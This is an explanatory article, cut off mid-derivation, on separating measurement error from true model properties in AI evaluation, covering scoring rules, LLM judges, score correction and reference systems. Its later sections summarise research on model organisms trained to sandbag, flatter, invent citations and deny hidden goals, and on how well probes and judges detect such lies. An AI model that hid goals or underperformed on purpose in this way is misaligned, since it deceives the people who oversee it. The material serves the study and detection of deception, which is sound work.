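# Separating measurement error from a model's true properties in AI evaluation

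## What an evaluation score records

An AI evaluation gives a model a score, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it complies with. The score depends as much on the procedure used to measure the model's behaviour as on the model itself, and that procedure has its own errors, as a thermometer or a blood test does. People who choose, release or regulate models often treat the score as a fact about the model alone.

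Social scientists call the procedure that produces a score a measurement instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count classifiers, annotation guidelines, scoring rules and aggregation functions among its parts. For language models, the list must also include the wording of the prompt and the generation settings, because both affect the score. It is best to define the instrument as everything used to obtain a score from the model.

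The discussion below focuses mainly on four kinds of instrument. A prompt template is the fixed wording that an evaluator puts around each test question, including any instructions on how to answer. An LLM judge is a second large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that grades the first one's responses. A linear probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, instead of its text. It takes a weighted sum of these numbers to predict, for instance, whether a statement is deceptive. A red-team pipeline generates attacks meant to elicit unwanted behaviour from a model, runs them and passes the responses to a judge. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge recorded a success.

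### The same answers under two scoring rules

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) audits MMAD, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) for models that read images. In one example, a model is shown a photograph of a factory part and asked whether the part is defective, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. The model replies, "The object is a nail." The code supplied with MMAD picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response, which here is "Yes", and marks the answer correct. A stricter rule would mark the response wrong because it contains no recognisable option, and a human reader would record that the model never answered.

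Hasan and Lwowski applied both rules to the same stored responses from five open models to 1,670 of these questions. Pixtral-12B scored 0.656 under the closest-spelling rule and 0.444 under the strict one, and Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.741 and 0.522. The other three models replied with clean option letters, and each scored the same under both rules. Testing only those three would not have shown that the choice of rule can change scores.

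Neither the strict rule nor the closest-spelling rule recovers what the models answered. Human readers labelled 110 of the unclear responses without seeing the correct answers or how the rules had scored them. They found that the models had committed to an option in only 23% of the responses, but the closest-spelling rule had marked 72% of the 110 correct. In 17%, the model had given the right answer in words, but the strict rule had marked it wrong.

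Other parts of the instrument can cause larger errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cybersecurity benchmark's software stopped generating text at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before the answer and scored an empty response. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. An error that large is easy to find once somebody reads the outputs, but the effects of prompt wording are harder to notice. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the same model gets different scores on the same items depending on the format of the prompt.

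The choice of scoring rule can also change how models rank. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares strict text matching with an LLM judge on the same predictions from twelve models, which answered questions about Indian financial regulation. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.273, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

### True property, estimand, bias and variance

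The true property is what the evaluator wants to know about the model, defined without reference to the instrument. In the factory example, it is how often the model reaches the right verdict on a part, regardless of who does the scoring. The estimand makes this property exact by specifying details such as which parts are included and how many attempts the model gets. Here, it is the share of photographs from this production line on which the model, asked once at its default settings, gives the right verdict.

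One score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* summarises it, is accuracy on only the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but the uncertainty for generalized accuracy is wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

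Bias is error that keeps its direction when the evaluator repeats the measurement. Variance is the spread of the readings across repetitions with different items, prompts, judges or fresh samples. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the standard example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

The reading on item *i* can be modeled as the true value for that item, plus a constant error *b*, plus a random error *e*ᵢ with mean zero. The score over *n* items is then the average true value, plus *b*, plus the average of the *e*ᵢ. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many items halve it. Adding items does not reduce *b*, because every reading contains it.

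*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports three runs of the same evaluation, in which GPT-4.1 judges a model's responses against a baseline's. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two runs, but the overall scores stayed close, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, because changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. Across eight differently worded versions of the judge's instructions, the score ranged from 49.36 to 53.87, and a shift caused by the instructions does not average out over prompts.

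Which errors repetition averages away depends on what is repeated. Sampling new responses to the same questions averages away the randomness in the model's output, but not the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first prediction variance and the second data variance. Repeating an LLM judge's comparisons also removes only some of the error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average when researchers repeated the comparison, and that GPT-4o-mini preferred the response shown first on 72% of questions. A majority vote over many trials can settle the flips, but it makes the preference for the first response more consistent instead of removing it.

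A judge's partiality to particular systems is variance to someone who can hire many judges and bias to someone who has one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out the consequence for benchmarks on which a judge rates each response on a 0–5 scale. Reliability, the share of relevant score variation that comes from real differences between systems, has a ceiling under a single judge that no number of items can lift. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand put that ceiling at 0.798 for current judges, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8. (Estimating such variance components takes a design of its own.)

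### The equation for a yes/no instrument

Many instruments give each response one of two labels, such as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless, or deceptive or honest. Sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) describe their errors. *Se* is the share of truly positive cases that the instrument marks positive, and *Sp* is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 in its worked example. If such a judge grades 1,000 responses, of which 600 are truly correct, it passes 90% of the correct ones (540) and 30% of the 400 incorrect ones (120). The score is 660 out of 1,000, or 0.66, while the true rate is 0.60.

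The general case is the same bookkeeping. A positive reading comes either from a true positive that the instrument caught or from a true negative that it got wrong. With θ for the true rate, the two contributions add up to:

expected reading = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this linear relation between true and measured rates for disease prevalence, with an imperfect test in place of the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for attack success rates. It also holds for a linear probe with a fixed threshold, because the algebra requires only two kinds of case and an error rate for each.

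Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

expected reading = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × θ

For the judge above this is 0.30 + 0.60 × θ.

| True rate | Expected reading | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0.30, and a perfect model scores 0.90. The score is correct only when true accuracy is 0.75, because the judge then wrongly rejects 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of all responses and wrongly passes 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%, and the errors cancel.

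A bigger test makes matters worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around a wrong score. With 100 responses and a reading of 0.66, the usual 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 0.57 to 0.75, which includes the true value of 0.60. With 10,000 responses and the same reading, it runs from about 0.65 to 0.67 and excludes the true value.

The slope of the line, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is known as Youden's J. *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed it for comparing medical tests. For this judge J is 0.6, so a true gap of ten points between two models appears as six, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Two judges with the same J can still give the same model different scores. As *Binary diagnostic tests* notes, sensitivity 0.7 with specificity 0.9 also gives 0.6, but that line starts at 0.10 instead of 0.30 and matches the true rate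 at 0.25.

When J is not zero, an evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate θ from the observed score. If the score is 0.66, for example, subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.30 and dividing by a J of 0.60 gives a true rate of 0.60. When J is zero, the score does not depend on θ, so no calculation can recover θ from it. A judge that passes 70% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones, for instance, gives every model a score of 0.70. A negative J can be corrected by swapping the judge's pass and fail labels. When J is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise in the score, by a factor of ten at J = 0.1.

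### When the concept is the problem

The equation requires each response to have a correct label. That is a modest assumption when the label is "the model chose option B", but for "the response is unsafe" it depends on a definition that somebody has to write down.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran the scorers of five safety benchmarks over the same responses from 13 open models. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer gave an unsafe rate of 0.97, while the other four gave about 0.45, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.12. Some of that spread may be judge error, but the scorers also define "unsafe" differently. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which gave 0.12, requires specific harmful details. Human labels cannot settle whether, for example, a general explanation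 of how data breaches expose private information is unsafe, because the labellers would first need a definition.

Wallach and colleagues therefore separate the debate over whether the definition captures what people care about from the debate over whether the instrument measures what the definition specifies. Calibration addresses only the second. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly definition: a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A text search would measure that with perfect sensitivity and specificity, so J would be 1 and the score would need no correction, but the score would be worthless as a measure of safety.

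Broad targets such as "reasoning" or "fairness" can reasonably be defined in several ways. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a structured specification of the concept before anyone writes instructions for a judge. Physical measurement has a milder form of the same problem. The glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines "definitional uncertainty" as the uncertainty that results from the finite detail in a definition.

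### The order of work

Separating an instrument's errors from a model's properties takes five steps, and the order matters:

1. State the estimand, including the definition of a positive case, the population of inputs and the conditions of the test.
2. Find reference systems: models or sets of outputs whose true property is already known, in some cases because researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose.
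3. Run the instrument on them and count its errors. For a yes/no instrument this yields sensitivity and specificity.
4. Correct the score of the model under study for those errors.
5. Check that the instrument makes the same errors on that model as it made on the reference systems.

The last step is the easiest to skip, since the formula returns a number either way. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that are "transportable" to the main study, and a small change to the running example shows why. Suppose the judge's specificity was 0.7 on the reference systems but is 0.8 on the new model, whose wrong answers are easier to recognise. A true rate of 0.60 now produces a score of 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. The evaluator, still assuming 0.7, corrects this to (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.53, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score.

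## Finding test systems whose true properties are known

Evaluators count an instrument's errors on reference systems, which range from exam questions with an answer key to models that researchers have trained to lie.

A good reference system meets four conditions:

- The evaluator knows the truth without using the instrument under test.
- The reference includes both positive and negative cases.
- The cases cover the range that the instrument will meet in use.
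- The instrument responds to the reference as it does to the real target.

A test set needs honest answers as well as lies, because a detector that flags everything would score perfectly on lies alone. The lies should also range from blatant to subtle. Suppose a detector catches 95% of blatant lies and 40% of subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. An evaluator who tests it only on blatant lies records a sensitivity of 0.95. The model under study lies in 20% of its answers, and half of those lies are subtle, so the detector's real sensitivity is 0.675 and it flags 0.135 + 0.04 = 17.5% of the answers. Correcting the 17.5% with the recorded sensitivity gives an estimated lie rate of (0.175 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 14%, when the true rate is 20%.

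### Commutability

The hardest condition to check is that the instrument treats the reference like the real target. Laboratory medicine calls this commutability.

Cytomegalovirus is dangerous to transplant patients, and doctors may start treatment when the amount of virus in the blood passes a threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies a standard with a stated concentration of the virus so that laboratories can get matching results. Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, diluted the standard in plasma, the liquid part of blood, and in whole blood. Their test gave 3.92 for the plasma version and 3.50 for the whole-blood version, on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten. Samples from 20 patients showed no such gap between plasma and whole blood. A laboratory that calibrated on the standard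 in whole blood would therefore add about 0.4 to every whole-blood reading to correct a shortfall that patients' samples don't have. Its results would be about 2.5 times too high, even if the standard's stated concentration were correct.

Calibrating different tests to a commutable standard brings their results closer together. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, manufacturers recalibrated their tests for a blood protein to a WHO standard that had passed the commutability check. The variation between tests on individual patient samples fell from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L.

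Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) point out in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that commutability is a property of a material and a pair of measurement procedures together. (CRMs are certified reference materials.) In AI evaluation, one procedure is the instrument and the other is whatever established the truth, such as an expert's reading. A reference is commutable for a yes/no instrument if the instrument has the same sensitivity and specificity on the reference as on the target. In the previous section, the reference was not commutable for the judge whose specificity was 0.7 on the reference systems and 0.8 on the new model. The same outputs might have been a good reference for another judge.

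### What each kind of reference can establish

| Reference system | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer key hidden from the judge | Whether an answer is correct | The key may contain errors |
| Outputs with human labels | Whether a text fits a written definition | Labellers see only the text |
| Null systems, which lack the property | How often the instrument gives false alarms | The system may have the property after all |
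| Networks built to compute a known function | Which components do the computation | They are small and artificial |
| Models with a prompt to behave in a certain way | What the prompt asked for | The model may be acting, or may believe the prompt |
| Model organisms, which researchers train to show a behaviour | What the model does | The model may not believe what its builders assume |

An answer key is the simplest source of truth. If the judge will later grade questions that have no key, it must not see the key during the test. Comparing a response with a given answer is easier than grading without one, so the judge's errors on the easier task are weak evidence of its errors on the harder one.

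Answer keys can contain many errors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model check WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help build weapons. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. The checking model makes mistakes too, but spot checks by hand found a similar rate of faulty questions.

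Errors in a key make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on equal numbers of responses labelled correct and incorrect, and a random tenth of the labels in each group are wrong. The judge's apparent sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and its apparent specificity is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. Youden's J drops from 0.60 to 0.48. Under these conditions, random errors at a rate ε multiply J by 1 − 2ε. If the evaluator uses the apparent figures to correct the earlier reading of 0.66, the result is 0.625 instead of the true 0.60.

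Errors that fall mostly on one class are harder to correct for. In one existing test of lying, a model counts as lying if it answers a WMDP question correctly under ordinary phrasings but wrongly once the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues checked the answers marked as correct in that dataset, and their checker disagreed with 13% of those in the "honest" samples and 34% of those in the "lies".

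Human labels work when everything that matters is on the page. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, draw a useful line here. They call a falsehood contextual if the conversation itself shows that the model had the facts, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model then tells the user that the test passed. Any careful reader can label that. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective: the same words could be true from another model, so no amount of reading settles the label. (People also disagree about cases that are on the page, which limits human labels in a different way.)

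Null systems let evaluators measure false alarms directly. One simple way to look for hidden goals is to ask the model about them. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary open model from Meta, and got false admissions on four of them, including one of having a hidden objective. They also asked about four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, a collection of models trained to conceal such behaviours. Ordinary Llama falsely admitted to these behaviours on 17.5–20% of the questions, and two ordinary Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on 0–2.5%. The specificity of asking is therefore about 0.8 on Llama and close to 1 on Qwen. An evaluator who assumed the Qwen figure also applied to Llama would mistake Llama's false admissions for evidence of hidden goals.

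The null system should therefore share its base model with the target. Even then, we are partly assuming that it lacks the property being tested. For example, nobody trained Llama to invent citations, but ordinary language models sometimes invent them anyway.

### Networks built to compute a known function

Some instruments try to find out how a network computes its answer by identifying a circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular task. Ordinary networks come with no list of the right components to check the result against. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, so whoever wrote the code already knows the circuit.

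Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, however, so these networks look little like trained ones. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from Tracr programs. During training, they ran a network on one input while swapping in a component's activations from a second input. If the component was part of the circuit, the network's output had to change as the known program's output would, and otherwise it had to stay the same. An earlier training method lacked the second requirement, and its networks used components outside the intended circuit.

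They also ran something close to a commutability test. They applied ACDC, a method for finding circuits, to compiled networks, their own networks and normally trained ones, then removed every component that ACDC left out of the circuit. Across a range of ACDC settings, accuracy in their networks tracked accuracy in the normally trained networks more closely than accuracy in the compiled networks did.

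That result covers ACDC, which works by intervening on the network. Other methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were unusually small. Two gradient-based methods did poorly on the benchmark, possibly because of the small gradients, although a third did about as well as ACDC. This weakens their argument that a method which fails on these simple networks will also fail on large models, since a gradient-based method's failure could come from how these networks were made.

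Networks with known circuits are still useful for comparing methods. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, could not show whether ACDC or a method called Subnetwork Probing was better. On these networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But each network is tiny and performs only one task, so good results on the benchmark don't establish that a method works on a full language model.

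### Telling a model to lie

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to prompt it to. Cooney and colleagues built a test set called Varied Deception from trivia questions, with 64 system prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. The resulting set has about 5,000 samples.

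A prompt establishes what a model was asked to do, but evaluators have to infer everything else, including whether its reply is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture and steady voice, then assured the president that all was well. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, where an author can write a lying character without lying to the reader.

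A model may instead believe the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, whereas a request to stop roleplaying almost always ended the MASK personas. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so that its false statements were honest mistakes. In a third case, Google's Gemma picked a wrong answer to a question about viruses and then explained in the same reply that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a serious deceiver would not have disclosed.

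Prompted lies are still good enough for comparing detectors, which is mainly what Cooney and colleagues use Varied Deception for. Doubtful labels matter much more when measuring a detector's absolute error rate.

### Training a model to lie

Hidden behaviour that comes from training is closer to what safety researchers worry about. It also makes the truth harder to establish.

Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Further training on chosen examples, known as fine-tuning, can easily make a model say that the sky is green. But the model might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in neither case is it lying. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to an opossum playing dead. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a guess about what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong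 answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. (They treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief predicts its behaviour.)

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of downloadable model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about:

- For three families, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose.
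- For another three, the developers had kept the secret word, the decoded instruction or the test triggers out of the training data. That rules out simple memorisation, but the models could still have learned a pattern of responses without any inner counterpart to the secret.
- The seventh, Gender Secret, had the best evidence. These models assume that the user is a man or a woman and deny it when asked, and their developers had shown that the assumption affects answers to new questions. In further tests, though, the original female version still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

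A detector may be right not to flag such a model's "lies", and if it does flag them, it may be detecting something else. This makes both good and bad earlier results on these organisms hard to interpret.

Cooney and colleagues then made their own model organisms by training each of seven behaviours into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently. Four behaviours came from AuditBench: avoiding requests that could harm animals, flattering users who seem to be Anthropic researchers, inventing citations on AI safety, and promoting itself over rival models. Two others were assuming that the user is a woman and assuming that the user is a man. The model with the last behaviour, the maths sandbagger, answered maths questions incorrectly in English but correctly in other languages. Each model denied its behaviour when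 asked.

To train them, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the base model's responses under that prompt, had another model make small edits, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses without the prompt. The responses included a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. One Gender Secret model writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user that it has no such information. The researchers kept a denial as a lie only if the chain of thought showed that the model believed otherwise.

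A model trained on such reasoning might repeat it by rote, so they also tested the models on tasks unlike the training data. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The Gender Secret models behaved as if they held the belief in 60% of these cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Some misses are expected, because the tasks made the user's gender relevant but didn't require the model to use it. The sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

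The test covered four detectors. The Apollo probe is a classifier on the model's activations, trained on true and false statements. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations at its yes or no answer when asked whether it just lied. For the Unrelated Questions classifier, the model answers 50 irrelevant yes/no questions after the statement, and the classifier checks the answers' probabilities for a pattern that indicates lying. The fourth detector is an LLM judge that reads both the reasoning and the answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance, and J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one.

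| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained organisms | J on trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 (the two base models) | 0.82 | 0.64 |

An evaluator who calibrated the Apollo probe on prompted lies would have assumed a J of about 0.70 for these organisms, but the actual J was 0.04. Prompted lies were therefore not a commutable reference for them.

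Training may not explain the whole drop, because the lies also changed in subject, from trivia to the model's own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues separated the two effects for Gender Secret by giving an untrained Qwen the original system prompt. Apollo and Unrelated Questions already scored at chance in that test (0.50 and 0.51), so training cannot explain their failure on this behaviour. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so training probably caused its decline.

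Part of the drop also comes from the thresholds the detectors use to separate lies from honest answers. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, does not depend on a threshold, and Apollo's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, although its yes/no classifications were nearly worthless.

In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors of this quality might help as one of several tools in an audit, but cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

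### The circularity of verifying a belief

The organisms' design favours reading the reasoning, so the judge's 0.82 isn't clear evidence that this method is better. To label a denial as a lie, someone has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already detect.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals its real belief in 60 of those cases. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of these 60 lies and 4 of the other 40, so its sensitivity is 0.58. An evaluator who keeps only the 60 verified lies will record 0.90. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favours the judge in this way. The filter also removes lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal from the probes' test, and nobody knows whether probes would find those easier or harder to detect.

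Other kinds of evidence about belief have their own problems. If researchers verify beliefs from activations, the test favours probes, which also read activations. Behaviour on other tasks, such as the French translation, is less prone to this bias because a detector that examines only the denial has no access to it. But that behaviour shows only that the model holds the belief while translating, and models' beliefs shift with context far more than people's do. Training history is weaker still, since Smith and colleagues note that even training designed to implant a belief sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. They expect better evidence from agents that act in the world, whose actions can contradict what they say.

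The reasoning channel may also become less useful. If future models can deceive without writing anything down, labels taken from the reasoning will mark that deception as honest.

### When the probes improve and one organism does not

A detector may do poorly on an organism because of a flaw in the detector or in the organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested better-trained probes on one organism of their own and on the seven newer-Qwen organisms from Cooney and colleagues. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all of which either contained contextual falsehoods or were honest counterparts. Their most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many words at once.

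Each organism answered questions about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. Denying its own goal counted as a lie, and denying the other goals counted as honest. The researchers removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for a "Yes" and a "No". The baseline was self-report, the probability the model itself assigned to admitting the lie.

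| Organism | Probe AUC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate | Self-report AUC | Probe AUC with an example of the behaviour in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flattering researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
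| Gender Secret (female) | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gender Secret (male) | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On five of the eight organisms the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. These figures should be compared with the earlier probes' AUC, because their balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65 is a different metric. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on similar questions, the median AUCs were 0.94 and 0.75 respectively. Simple single-layer probes trained on the new data reached 0.74–0.86, so roughly half the gap or more comes from the flexible design of their probe. The rest could come from the training data, the choice of questions or other differences between the studies.

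So the earlier probes had missed available information. The new probes may still not be ready for use, because a probe with a high AUC can catch few lies when false alarms must be rare. On self-promotion, the AUC was 0.90, but the probe caught only 17% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. The self-report baseline also matched the probe's median AUC of 0.91.

The eighth organism, Bird Labs, steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company of that name if the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and behaves normally if it says the user is on the free tier. On new questions, it recommended the company 158 times out of 159 in the enterprise setting and never in the free-tier setting, and it denied having the goal in both. The design is particularly good because the same denial is a lie in the enterprise setting and apparently true in the free-tier setting,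 while the prompts differ by only one line. At one fixed threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. The free-tier denials still scored somewhat higher than denials of unrelated goals (AUC 0.75), so either the topic affected the probe somewhat or some trace of the goal remained.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths sandbagger's label is wrong and that, when the model denies underperforming, it may not believe that it does. A separate tool that answers questions about a model's activations also did worst on this organism, with an AUC of 0.80. When the researchers put an example of the model's own sandbagging earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

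The rise fits the researchers' explanation, but it could also have another cause. A botched maths answer earlier in the conversation is visible evidence against the denial, so an introspective falsehood becomes much closer to a contextual one. The probe was trained on contextual falsehoods, so it should improve regardless of what the model believed before. The belief was not simply missing from the original replies either, because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning stated the goal. In the separate comparison, which left that reasoning in place, the probe still reached only 0.70. The researchers also suggest that wording may make the probe less accurate, since this organism tends to reason that it "is trained to" underperform, while others reason that they know or do something. The experiments do not show whether the label is wrong or the probe is weak, so evaluators still have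 no sensitivity figure for this organism.

Because the reasoning filter also selected these lies, the circularity remains, although the main test hid the reasoning from the probe.

### Choosing and documenting a reference system

1. Decide whether the property concerns the text of a response, the model's behaviour, its internal computation or its beliefs. Choose a kind of reference that can establish it.
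2. Record how each label came about and which channel it used: visible text, reasoning, activations or behaviour on other tasks. Report detectors that use the same channel separately.
3. Match the negatives to the positives in base model, topic and style of question, and include a null system.
4. Include subtle and borderline cases, and give error rates for easy and hard cases separately.
5. Check a random sample of labels by hand. Count the cases that filters removed and say why.
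6. Label a small sample from the real target by a trusted method, run the instrument on it and compare its error rates with those on the reference.
7. Publish the model versions, prompts, training data, labels and exclusions.

A rule that Linsinger and colleagues used suits the comparison in step 6. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and calculates a confidence interval for the observed difference. The reference is commutable if the whole interval lies within the limit, and not commutable if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as most of their results for metals in blood were.

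Small samples will usually be inconclusive. Suppose the judge catches 450 of 500 positives on the reference and 40 of 50 on the target, and the limit is five percentage points. The target's rate is ten points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +1 points, so the true difference could be within the limit or beyond it. Even if the judge caught 90% of positives on both, the evaluator would need about 190 labelled positives from the target to show that the reference is commutable for sensitivity.

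Trusted labels for a target model's hidden beliefs usually do not exist, so step 6 is impossible. The evaluator can instead test the instrument on several different references, such as prompted lies, model organisms with different behaviours and a matched null system, and report the full range of error rates rather than picking one.

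## Correcting an LLM judge's score for a single model

An LLM judge usually grades text that people can read and label too, so its error rates are much easier to measure than a lie detector's. Once the evaluator has them, the earlier calculation of the true rate applies. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The procedure has five steps:

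1. Run the judge on *n* outputs of the model and record the share it passes, *p*.
2. Collect a calibration set in which people have labelled *m*₁ responses correct and *m*₀ incorrect. Run the same judge on it, with the same prompt and settings.
3. Estimate sensitivity from the *m*₁ correct responses and specificity from the *m*₀ incorrect ones.
4. Calculate the corrected score, (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).
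5. Calculate an interval that includes the sampling error in all three estimates.

The judge from the earlier example passes 660 of 1,000 outputs. On the calibration set, it passes 90 of 100 correct responses and rejects 70 of 100 incorrect ones. The corrected score is again 0.60, which is outside the usual interval around the naive score, 0.66 ± 0.03.

### The uncertainty in the corrected score

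The formula combines three estimates, and each comes from a finite sample. If the samples are independent, the variance of the corrected score is a sum of three parts. Each part is the variance of one estimate times the square of how far the corrected score moves when that estimate moves. Differentiating the formula gives a movement of 1/*J* for the raw score, (1 − θ)/*J* for specificity and −θ/*J* for sensitivity, where *J* is Youden's J and θ is the true rate. Squaring these and adding up gives:

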